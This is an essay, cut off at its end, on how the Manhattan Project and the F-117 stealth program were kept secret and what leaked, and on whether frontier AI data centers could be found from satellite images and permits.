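General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project from September 1942, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how far he took this:

- Managers put employees in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work.
- Engineers cut up the blueprints for the production plants so that no one who held a piece could see what the whole was for.
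- Equipment makers had to manufacture an item in one place and assemble it in another.
- Plant managers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

At one Oak Ridge plant, young women sat in front of large machines and turned dials whenever the readings drifted. They didn't know they were steering streams of uranium ions. Officials gave workers there a plausible but false account of the process.

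The rules also covered scientists. In June 1943 Groves agreed with the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories on what their staffs could tell each other. The agreement named the people who could exchange information and ruled out some topics, including the production reactors and the project's schedule. The physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself.

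Los Alamos was the main exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to let the scientists talk fairly freely among themselves. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber began a course of lectures for new arrivals by telling them they had come to build a bomb. The laboratory also held a regular colloquium on its technical problems, which Groves disliked but tolerated. To make up for this openness, the army isolated the community behind a fence and had censors read its mail.

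### What secrecy cost in speed

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, told a committee of Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He blamed the delay on compartmentalization, which he said had kept apart the facts that together would have shown that the country could produce enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs.

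Without the eighteen-month delay that Szilard blamed on secrecy, the bomb would have been ready in early 1944, before the Normandy landings. His estimate is hard to test, and he had quarreled with the army for years. But most of the delay he described probably came before Groves took over. Roosevelt had already approved plants to enrich uranium by the end of 1942, so someone had connected the relevant findings by then. The smaller, civilian program that preceded the army's had adopted strict compartmentalization in 1940, and Wellerstein notes that some other participants also thought it had too much secrecy too soon.

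Other scientists complained about the later period. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after a month, saying that working under the security policy was like having "three hands tied behind your back". James Franck, a German-born physicist at Chicago, conceded after the war that the officers had needed to be strict, but thought the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time. But Groves believed the rules made scientists more efficient by keeping them off other people's problems.

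The project still produced a working weapon about three years after the decision to build one, a pace no other country has matched. Compartmentalization probably does the most damage early on, when nobody knows which facts are related. Once a plant is running, managers can work out in advance what each operator needs to know.

### Newspapers and Congress

The government had no system for blocking American newspaper stories before publication, so on June 28, 1943 the Office of Censorship sent editors and broadcasters a confidential request not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons, uranium and several other elements. Groves had been reluctant because he feared the list itself would reveal too much. The office also persuaded him to let papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some local news, because total silence about thousands of new residents would have seemed more suspicious.

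The voluntary censorship system leaked. In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state. Tennessee papers quoted a general referring to secret work near Oak Ridge on a weapon that might end the war. The worst leak, according to *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013), was a March 1944 Cleveland Press article by a columnist who had vacationed in New Mexico. He named Los Alamos and Oppenheimer, described the guards and reported rumors of huge explosions. He also repeated a rumor that Oppenheimer was building a ray to stop aircraft engines. The censors stopped *Time* from following up, and Groves considered having the columnist drafted and sent to the Pacific until he learned that the man was in his sixties.

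Groves applied his rules to Congress too. At first the War Department paid for the bomb with money Congress had given the Army Corps of Engineers. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year, too much to take quietly from other budgets. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, briefed seven of the 531 members of Congress: three House leaders in February and four senators in June.

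The seven agreed to hide the money, which went into the 1944 military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who searched the records, puts the sum at $800 million in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. She found no sign that anyone questioned it in the floor debates. One senator learned of his briefing by telephone an hour beforehand and was told not to mention it even to his staff. The lack of scrutiny also made it easier to overspend. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* notes that Bush originally told Roosevelt to expect a cost of $400 million, a fifth of the final total.

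A few members became suspicious anyway. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on waste in defense spending, asked about the project, but Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. In early 1945 Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to oppose the War Department's budget unless he could see the sites, and that May he toured Oak Ridge with four colleagues. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) wrote in a memo about the project's dealings with Congress that members had also heard a good deal about it from their constituents.

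Even after becoming vice president in January 1945, Truman knew almost nothing about the atomic bomb project. Stimson gave him a full report on April 25, nearly two weeks after Roosevelt's death made him president. Henry Wallace, the vice president before him, had known about the project since 1941, so Roosevelt was choosing which individuals to tell rather than excluding all vice presidents.

Officials later called the bomb the best-kept secret of the war, but Wellerstein thinks the army's work on some kind of atomic weapon was closer to an "open secret" in Washington, according to the History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. Most people who had heard the rumors didn't know the technical details and had no reason to single them out from all the other rumors about secret weapons.

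### What reached the Soviet Union

The secrecy itself alerted a Soviet physicist to a possible bomb program. American physicists began withholding papers on uranium fission in 1940. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a nuclear physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, noticed that articles on fission had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one, according to a profile by Scientific Russia.

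Stalin started a small program in late 1942 or early 1943. A summary published with a letter by Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, credits both pressure from Soviet scientists and reports from spies. Flyorov could infer from missing articles that a foreign program probably existed, but not how to make a bomb, which the spies could help the Soviets learn.

| Spy | Position | What he passed on |
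|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team | The design of the plutonium bomb, and data on separating uranium |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos who offered his services to the Soviets at 19 | Bomb design and methods of separating uranium |
| David Greenglass | Army sergeant and machinist at Los Alamos | Sketches, and part of a triggering mechanism |
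| George Koval | Soviet-trained agent drafted into the US Army, who monitored radiation at Oak Ridge and Dayton, Ohio | Information on the plants, including the production of polonium for the bomb's neutron source |

The most valuable secret the Soviets stole was the design of the plutonium bomb. Plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity that would set off a simple bomb too early, before most of the fuel could react. Los Alamos solved this with implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. The amount of plutonium needed for a chain reaction falls with the square of its density, so doubling the density cuts the amount to a quarter. The Soviets received the design from two spies, and having two sources gave them some assurance that it wasn't an American trick. This mattered to scientists who expected to be shot if the first test failed.

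The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that spies, who made up less than 0.1% of the project's employees, passed on about 10,000 pages in total. That was enough to include details of machinery as well as general ideas. American agents caught Soviet sources at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories, but they didn't learn about those at Los Alamos until after the war. Physicists at Los Alamos could talk freely, which helped them solve problems but also gave Fuchs and Hall access to more information.

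Army security had several weaknesses. Groves needed the best physicists quickly, and some of them sympathized with the Soviet Union. He personally cleared Oppenheimer, whom he considered essential, over the objections of security officers. Army intelligence and the FBI shared the job of catching spies and distrusted each other. The essay, drawing on Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* (2021), also suggests that hiding the project from American politicians diverted attention from Soviet espionage. Groves told Congress after the war that his security staff had concentrated on stopping leaks and careless talk rather than on finding disloyal employees.

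Kokotajlo's comparison is therefore largely accurate, since the project did hide more from Congress than from the Soviet Union. But the Soviets had years to learn about it and several well-placed volunteers to help them, and most members of Congress were content not to ask about the project.

### The Smyth Report

Within a week of bombing Hiroshima, the United States published an official account of how it had made the bomb. Smyth wrote it, and Groves approved its release. Officials thought citizens of a democracy ought to know something about such a weapon. They also expected reporters and tens of thousands of former employees to start talking, and hoped that one approved text would make clear what those people could say.

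Groves believed that the secrets worth keeping were technical details, and the Smyth Report left out implosion entirely. His critics thought the general outline was valuable too, because a country starting from nothing could save time by knowing which methods had worked. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin argues that the critics were mostly right. The Soviets used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of engineers with no background in the field. Spies filled in some of what it omitted. Stalin had chosen to follow the American route closely because he thought it was the quickest and safest.

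### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on August 29, 1949, four years after the first American test. Groves had thought it might take the Soviets twenty years.

Historians disagree about how much of this speed came from spying. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that without it the Soviets would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than they did. Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists didn't trust the stolen material and so checked and repeated much of the work themselves. He accepts that the spying spared them a great deal of uncertainty.

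*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* agrees with Holloway, reasonably, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. But a bomb design is useful only to a country that has the plutonium to build it. The first Soviet plutonium-production reactor started up in June 1948, and the first bomb test came fourteen months later. If Soviet scientists could have worked out implosion themselves while waiting for plutonium, the stolen design saved little time, and the information that helped them build reactors and plants may have been more useful.

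Even by Holloway's estimate, the Soviets would have needed only six or seven years on their own. Groves was wrong mainly because he underestimated Soviet science and industry.

A couple of years can still matter. According to the same essay, Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his new bomb would deter the Americans. He had other reasons, including the communist victory in China, so a later Soviet bomb might not have prevented the Korean War.

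### What a stolen design couldn't supply

Most of the project's money went to producing uranium-235 and plutonium, two materials that can sustain the explosive chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers have to separate it by its tiny difference in weight. Oak Ridge did this in stages, with one plant raising the share to 0.86%, a second to 23% and a third to an average of 84%.

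Plutonium was also slow to make. Hanford got about 225 grams from each ton of uranium that went through its reactors. The Nagasaki bomb contained roughly 6 kilograms, which required around 27 tons of uranium fuel, a reactor, and a chemical plant that could handle intensely radioactive material by remote control.

The United States and Britain tried to keep the world's best uranium ore from the Soviets by buying it up. The Soviets' poorer ore made enriching enough uranium-235 slow and expensive, but it was good enough for producing plutonium, which implosion made usable in a bomb. Because the Western powers had failed to keep the implosion design secret, their control of the ore was less effective.

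Skill was another obstacle. Machining plutonium or casting explosives to the right shape involves tacit knowledge, which a spy can't photograph. A government can bring home people who have learned it, but the Soviets didn't fully trust returning agents such as Koval and made limited use of them.

Skilled people greatly helped Britain's bomb program, but they couldn't replace factories. Several British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, joined the program, yet Britain didn't test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviets. It had decided to build one only in 1947, on a smaller budget, and it needed its own reactors first.

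The Nth Country Experiment, which the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran from 1964 to 1967, tested only bomb design. The laboratory hired young physicists with new doctorates and no nuclear weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. Three took part, with no more than two working at a time. They chose implosion, partly because the simpler uranium bomb seemed too easy to impress anyone. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and weapons experts told them what the result would have been. After about three person-years of work, they produced a design that the laboratory judged credible.

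The experiment shows that two decades of classification hadn't kept the basic design of a bomb out of reach of capable newcomers, but not that they could have built one. They didn't have to obtain plutonium, machine it or test real explosives, and the experts' answers spared them many failures. They also knew from the start that implosion worked.

The government also failed to keep the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb secret. In 1979 it went to court to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland, who had little scientific training. He had pieced together the principle from interviews, visits to weapons plants and published material. During the case, a researcher found a classified weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur that contained similar information, and the government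 dropped the case. The magazine published the article that November.

By suing, officials confirmed that Morland was at least partly right, which the government's usual policy of refusing to comment is meant to prevent. The article still wasn't enough to build a hydrogen bomb, because these weapons use an ordinary atomic bomb as a trigger, and a country needs the scarce material to make one. The government also kept its legal power, and Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) dates the most recent use of that power to classify privately produced information to 2001.

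### Which conditions did the protecting

Groves most wanted to keep the project secret from Germany and Japan, but they barely tested his system. Germany decided in early 1942 that it couldn't build a bomb in time to affect the war, and American investigators found no confirmed Axis spying on the project. A German analyst who took the idea of a bomb seriously could have learned a lot from the Cleveland Press article, and Wellerstein thinks the project was lucky.

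Secrecy at home depended on the war. Editors gave up good stories and congressional leaders hid the project's funding because they believed lives were at stake. Workers accepted jobs that nobody would explain to them. The government was the only buyer, so nobody had to advertise the bomb. The secrecy had to last only about three years, until President Truman announced the bomb.

None of this did much to stop the Soviet Union, which was held back instead by the work of finding uranium, building reactors and training people to run them. The same obstacle still slows would-be nuclear states, long after the basic designs became public, because they must make, buy or steal enriched uranium or plutonium, and other governments know to watch for it. AI chips may be the closest equivalent to these materials for frontier AI, while stealth aircraft have no equivalent.

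## How stealth aircraft stayed secret

Unlike an atomic bomb, a stealth aircraft needs no scarce material. The F-117 was probably mostly aluminum, and many of its parts came from other planes. The United States had to protect the aircraft's shape, its coatings and the skill needed to make both. The Air Force flew the F-117 for more than seven years before the Pentagon admitted it existed, although the Soviet Union had known since 1975 that the Americans were working on stealth.

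### A Soviet theory that anyone could read

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo from an aircraft. The strength of the echo depends on the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how much of the wave it sends back. The waves spread out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance:

P ∝ σ / R⁴

The strength of a radar echo is proportional to the aircraft's radar cross-section and inversely proportional to the fourth power of its distance. In 1974 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to cut the distance at which Soviet radars could detect an American aircraft to a tenth, which meant cutting the cross-section by a factor of 10,000. Westwick (2021) points out in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* that an aircraft 10,000 times smaller would be the size of a gnat. The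 engineers had to get the same effect from a plane of normal size.

Stealth aircraft evade radar mostly through their shape. A flat panel tilted away from the radar reflects most of the wave elsewhere, as a tilted mirror does with light. But the panel's edges still scatter some of the wave in other directions, and earlier theory handled edges badly. Ufimtsev (1962), in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, worked out the effect of the extra electric currents that flow near an edge. Stealth designers need to account for this effect because edges produce much of the echo that remains after the main reflections have been tilted away.

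Pyotr Ufimtsev worked at the Soviet Defense Ministry's main radar institute, but the Soviet military neither classified his theory nor used it, according to Richelson (2013). In 1971, the US Air Force produced an unclassified translation of more than 200 pages. Engineers at Northrop, an aerospace company, had requested it, according to From Balloons to Drones' *#BookReview*. Denys Overholser, an engineer at the rival company Lockheed, read the translation and saw how to calculate an aircraft's radar cross-section before anyone built it.

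Overholser turned the idea into a computer program called Echo 1, which calculated the echo from each flat panel and combined the results. Computers of the time handled flat surfaces much better than curves, so the F-117 was designed with flat, angled panels. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Denys Overholser, Stealth Pioneer Whose Work Led to the F-117* recounts his estimate that an early design, the "Hopeless Diamond", would reflect one-thousandth as much as Lockheed's D-21 reconnaissance drone. By the fourth-power rule, a radar would have to be five to six times closer to detect it than to detect the drone.

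The Soviets had Ufimtsev's theory first and let the Americans use it. American companies had radar theorists on staff, better computers and two decades of government-funded research on how objects scatter radar. They also had more reason to care, since American planes had to get past Soviet radar. The theory led to more than one design. Westwick thinks Northrop used Ufimtsev's work more than Lockheed did, and Northrop's B-2 bomber is smooth and curved.

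Even when the science is public, a government can hide the test results, the manufacturing methods, and the fact that someone has made it work. This protection lasts only until a rival recognizes how the science can be used and has the engineers to apply it. A clear photograph of the F-117's flat panels would have given a radar specialist a strong hint.

### From Have Blue to the F-117

Lockheed first built two small demonstrators, called Have Blue, to prove that the idea worked.

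| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1, 1977 | Have Blue flies for the first time |
| December 1978 | The Air Force decides to develop the F-117 |
| August 22, 1980 | The Secretary of Defense announces that stealth technology exists |
| June 18, 1981 | The F-117 flies for the first time |
| October 26, 1983 | The first F-117 unit is ready for combat |
| November 1988 | The Pentagon admits that the F-117 exists |
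| April 21, 1990 | The Air Force shows the aircraft to the public up close |

The program began at Confidential, the lowest level of classification. Westwick writes that it moved to special access status in 1976, while the House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981) dates the tighter secrecy to 1977. Either way, the restrictions were in place before Have Blue flew.

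Workers assembled the two demonstrators, which together cost $37 million, in a cordoned-off area of Lockheed's plant in Burbank, California. Lockheed then shipped them to Groom Lake, the remote Nevada test site also known as Area 51. Even there, they had a camouflage pattern meant to hide their shape from onlookers, according to the F-117 Stealth Fighter Association's *F-117 Development*. Scofield's *1 Dec 1977* counts 88 flights between the two aircraft. Mechanical problems destroyed both.

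Lockheed later built 59 F-117s for the Air Force, plus five test aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) describes how the Air Force hid them. Each new aircraft traveled at night, inside a C-5 cargo plane, to an airfield at Tonopah, Nevada, about 160 miles from Las Vegas. By 1990 some 2,500 military personnel and 1,000 civilians worked there. Many lived near Nellis Air Force Base, on the edge of Las Vegas, and flew to Tonopah each week on a chartered Boeing 727. They came home four days later and couldn't tell their families where they had been.

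The unit also had a cover story that its pilots tested electronics on the A-7, an older attack plane. They did fly some A-7s. At Tonopah, work often began an hour after sunset, and crews slept through the day in locked dormitories with blacked-out windows.

This was milder isolation than at Los Alamos, because families could stay in an ordinary city and the staff were volunteers on three-year tours. But the arrangement made flying harder. Two F-117s crashed, in July 1986 and October 1987, mainly because their pilots became disoriented. The cockpit layout contributed, according to the magazine, and flying only at night probably did too. The unit's commander said training became much easier after 1988, when pilots could fly in daylight and see outside.

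### The announcement in 1980

By the summer of 1980 the stealth program's annual budget was perhaps 100 times what it had been at the start, and many more officials, contractors and members of Congress had to know about it. In June the *Washington Post* mentioned a secret bomber that radar couldn't see. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, decided to ignore the story. Fuller reports followed in August, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed at a press conference on the 22nd that stealth technology existed and that the United States had flown aircraft using it.

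Perry then listed what would remain secret: the specific techniques, how well each one worked, the characteristics of the aircraft, the budgets and the schedules (*Pentagon News Conference*, Air Force Magazine, 1980). Brown also refused to name the contractors, because that would tell spies where to look. He was more relaxed about the science, and told reporters that stealth involved "no new fundamental law". He also asked why the reporters had all come if, as one of them said, the bomber hadn't seemed much of a secret a year earlier.

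Brown later told Congress that he had admitted the program's existence to create a "firebreak" protecting the details that would help the Soviets find a defense. He argued that saying nothing would have amounted to confirming the story and set reporters competing for technical details.

The House subcommittee that investigated didn't believe this. It concluded that Brown had made the announcement to help President Carter in an election year, and that official confirmation was worth far more to the Soviets than rumors. The timing was suspicious. Benjamin Schemmer, editor of the *Armed Forces Journal*, had written a detailed article from unclassified sources in 1978 and held it back at the Pentagon's request. On August 18, 1980, Perry gave him new information and urged him to publish it by the 21st. On August 20, Perry briefed the full House committee and told it that absolute secrecy was essential.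 Schemmer's *US Has Been Flying Virtually Invisible Aircraft for Over Two Years* reported that only a few dozen officials had known the details and that the Pentagon had told no allies.

The subcommittee couldn't establish whether the White House had planned the original leaks. Whatever Brown's motives, his new limit on disclosure mostly held. The public knew from 1980 that stealth aircraft existed, but the shape of the F-117 stayed secret for another eight years.

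Without official details, outsiders guessed at what stealth aircraft looked like. *Newsweek* reported in 1980 that designers were getting rid of flat surfaces and sharp corners. That was a fair description of the later B-2, but the F-117 was made up of flat surfaces and sharp corners. In 1986 the Testor Corporation, a toy and hobby company, sold a plastic model of an imagined "F-19" stealth fighter with smooth, rounded lines. The model sold very well but looked little like the real aircraft.

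Compartmentalization apparently kept the real design of stealth aircraft even from intelligence analysts judging how well the Soviets could counter them. In 1985, American intelligence agencies produced a Top Secret estimate of how the Soviets might react to stealth. Richelson found that its drawing of a stealth aircraft came from *Aviation Week* and was badly wrong.

The program's size and cost were harder to hide. *What You Don't See Is What You Get*, a press article published while the Pentagon was still concealing the planes, reported at least 50 Lockheed strike fighters at $40 million to $50 million each. The Air Force later gave the true figures as 59 aircraft at $42.6 million each.

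### What the Soviets did with what they knew

The Soviets first learned of stealth from American trade magazines, within a year of the first studies, and they continued to follow Western press coverage. In a 1988 memo, the CIA found that one journalist, Bill Sweetman, accounted for 40% of the references to Western press reports in Soviet writing on stealth. The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* quotes the agency's view that the Soviets "likely have a good understanding" of the American programs and might already have a prototype.

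That prediction was wrong. Russia didn't show a prototype stealth fighter until about 2009, 26 years after the F-117 entered service. The collapse of the Soviet Union explains part of the delay, so secrecy and difficult engineering can't account for all of it.

Stealth aircraft are hard to build even with good information. The panels had to fit to unusually fine tolerances, and many of the radar-absorbing coatings changed properties with temperature, pressure and humidity. Much of the necessary skill was tacit knowledge on the factory floor. Kelly Johnson, founder of Lockheed's secret projects division, the Skunk Works, said the Soviets couldn't have copied its earlier SR-71 spy plane even from the blueprints, because they couldn't cut, shape and weld titanium well enough.

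Press reports also misled the Soviets about performance. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ran from 5 square meters down to a millionth of a square meter. By the fourth-power rule, a radar that could detect an aircraft with the larger cross-section at 470 kilometers would detect one with the smaller at only about 10. Even a Soviet planner who knew the bomber existed could hardly design a defense from estimates that varied so widely.

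American officials had mixed feelings about keeping stealth secret. President Reagan's science adviser pointed out that a weapon nobody knows about can't deter anyone. The Soviets learned from Brown's announcement that their air defenses, which had cost them tens of billions of dollars, might soon be nearly useless, but not how to fix the problem.

### Insiders and suppliers

Press reports revealed little about methods. Engineers working on the aircraft could have revealed much more, and at least two tried to sell what they knew.

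Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at Northrop's plant in Pico Rivera, California, was deep in debt when he contacted Soviet diplomats in 1984. The FBI found out and sent two agents posing as KGB officers. Over three meetings that December, according to the FBI's *The Spy Who Struck Out* (2004), he handed over manuals and blueprints he had carried out of the plant under his coat. The agents paid him $25,000 and arrested him on December 18. He pleaded guilty the following March and received a life sentence. The Soviets apparently got nothing from him, but Northrop's security hadn't stopped him from taking the documents. ABC World News Tonight (1984) reported that the FBI was reviewing apparently serious security violations at the plant.

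Noshir Gowadia sold mainly his expertise. He worked at Northrop from about 1968 to 1986 and helped design the B-2's propulsion system, including features that make it harder to detect. He lost his security clearance in 1997. Between 2003 and 2005 he made six trips to China, where he helped engineers design an exhaust nozzle that would hide a cruise missile from heat-seeking missiles. China paid him at least $110,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison*. A jury convicted him in August 2010. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *B-2 'father' gets 32 years* reports that the jury also found he had told the Swiss government and businesses in Germany and Israel how close a heat-seeking missile would have to be to lock on to a B-2.

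A search at the factory gate might have caught Cavanagh, but it would not have stopped Gowadia, who was still selling his skills 17 years after he left Northrop. Both men wanted money, whereas several Manhattan Project spies acted from political conviction. *Decade of the Spy*, a history of American counterintelligence, describes the same general pattern in the 1980s.

Submarine secrets reached the Soviets through suppliers as well as spies. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold them codes from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985, and from the decoded messages their navy learned how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke Western export rules by selling the Soviets computer-controlled equipment that could mill smoother, quieter propellers. Quieter Soviet submarines had begun to appear before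 the machines arrived, so the sale can't explain all of the improvement. The Soviets also seem to have had trouble with quality control in their shipyards, and careless work can make even a well-designed submarine noisy. But advanced milling machines had many civilian uses, so companies made them for sale and the Soviets could buy some of the skill they lacked. They couldn't do the same for stealth aircraft, because no company sold a machine for making them.

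### Why one customer made secrecy cheap

The Air Force paid for the whole F-117 program, which cost about $6.56 billion, and took every aircraft. Lockheed therefore had no reason to advertise the plane or show it to other buyers. Airlines had no use for stealth, so Lockheed lost no civilian sales by keeping the plane secret. Lockheed also made an airliner, the L-1011, which it could keep selling openly while the Skunk Works built the F-117.

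The government could also leave the aircraft unused. In 1986 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger kept the F-117 out of the American air raid on Libya because he didn't want to reveal it. The Air Force first used it in combat in Panama in December 1989, more than six years after it was ready. The Air Force could wait because it didn't need the planes to earn money, whereas an AI company normally needs customers to use its models.

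As the only customer, the government also had control over its contractors, which no one would have had if the companies had been competing for private buyers. DARPA and the Air Force kept the Lockheed and Northrop teams apart so that a spy at one company would learn little about the other. But when DARPA's managers liked a Lockheed proposal for an aircraft that was all wing, they hinted at the idea to Northrop, which later used it for the B-2.

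Secrecy saved some money and time. With few auditors and little questioning from Congress, Lockheed took Have Blue from contract to first flight in 20 months and the F-117 in 31. But a high-level clearance could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take months, during which the employee drew a salary but couldn't work on stealth. Security added perhaps 15% to the cost of the B-2, by Westwick's account, and classification made it harder for the bomber's designers to talk to the people building it.

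The B-2 was also too expensive to escape attention for long. Only a few members of Congress had known about the early stealth work, and they had to persuade their colleagues to approve money for something they couldn't describe. By the mid-1980s the bomber's rising cost had drawn political scrutiny, and the Pentagon could no longer count on Congress to fund the program without asking questions.

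## Whether the computing sites can be hidden

A frontier data center is harder to hide than an F-117, which the Air Force could ship to Nevada inside a cargo plane and keep in a hangar until dark. The data center stays in one place and gives off heat for as long as its chips are running. Anyone who can buy satellite images can find many of the large ones and estimate their computing capacity, but learning what the chips are doing is much more difficult.

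### What gives a data center away

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how that research group finds sites for its public map of AI data centers. Three features together distinguish them from warehouses and factories:

- cooling equipment, usually units with large fans on the roof or beside the building
- a row of backup generators, usually diesel
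- an electrical substation nearby

The search often starts with a news report. The group's staff once knew only that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

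Observers get plenty of warning when a large site is being built. It opens in stages over months or years, and even free, low-resolution satellite images show when builders clear the land and put up the walls.

Paperwork can reveal more than the images do. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the power of each. It may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. In China, developers of data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai stated in permit documents that they planned to use Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from sale there, according to a Bloomberg investigation reported by Tom's Hardware. A government building its own data center might publish none of this, but the cooling equipment on the roof would still be visible from above.

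Buying the chips would also leave evidence. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. A secret project that needed tens of thousands of new chips would have to order them from suppliers that have many other customers, some of them foreign.

### Estimating capacity from a photograph

Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power from its cooling equipment. Staff count the units and fans in an image, then use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to work out how much heat the equipment can remove. The calculation is:

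IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computers use. The overhead accounts for the heat that lights and power supplies also give off. Dividing the IT power by the power one chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips.

Staff counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit for the building works out to almost exactly the same figure.

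Other estimates have been less precise. Where staff had an independent figure, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. But they had adjusted the model using those same figures, so it may do worse on new sites. Their further analysis suggests that estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, this mistake led to an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a building that could not plausibly use that much. Some buildings, including Amazon's standard design, have no obvious cooling fans outside, though the group expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

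In November 2026 the group published *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which used commercial satellite images to measure Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so Cottier and Bye ruled it out as a location for powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with an estimated 286 megawatts of IT power.

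Satellite images also showed signs that buildings were in use. One showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running.

To estimate computing capacity from power, they needed to know which chips were inside. They inferred this from Huawei's sales over time, assuming that chips go into service about four months after sale. They estimated about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. The largest data center in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity.

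The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a fourfold range, even though Huawei hadn't tried to hide the site. Huawei's documents describe the type of server it uses there. Without them, an analyst might not know whether the buildings held Huawei's 910C chips, which have about three quarters of the performance of an H100, or smuggled Nvidia B200s, which have about 2.5 times that of an H100. Satellite images are therefore more useful for estimating a site's power than its computing capacity.

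### How detection depends on size

In 2025 the AI researcher Joshua Clymer released a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. It found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts and included at least one small university cluster. The sample is too small to show exactly where detection starts to fail. Someone searching a whole country would also need to know how often the program flags ordinary buildings, because a person would have to check each false alarm.

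Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten relied partly on Clymer's results in *How to Catch a GPU*, which they published in July 2026. They asked how small a data center could be before outsiders stopped being able to find it:

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | If nobody is hiding it | If the operator is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Outsiders can find it | Hiding it is difficult, but nobody can rule it out |
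| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Outsiders can usually find it | Nobody can rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Much harder to find | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost impossible to recognize from outside | Almost impossible to recognize from outside |

Cooling is the main reason for the drop. A 10-megawatt site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs the kind of cooling plant that usually serves a much larger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like what hospitals and hotels use.

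There are also many more small sites to check. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their 10-megawatt threshold rests on a single analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies can probably find smaller sites, because they have better satellites and can combine the images with intercepted messages and reports from informers. It is much less certain how well a determined government could hide a larger site, because there is hardly any public research on the question.

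### Under the sea

The seabed is one of the few hiding places that researchers have examined in detail. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a training run there on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips.

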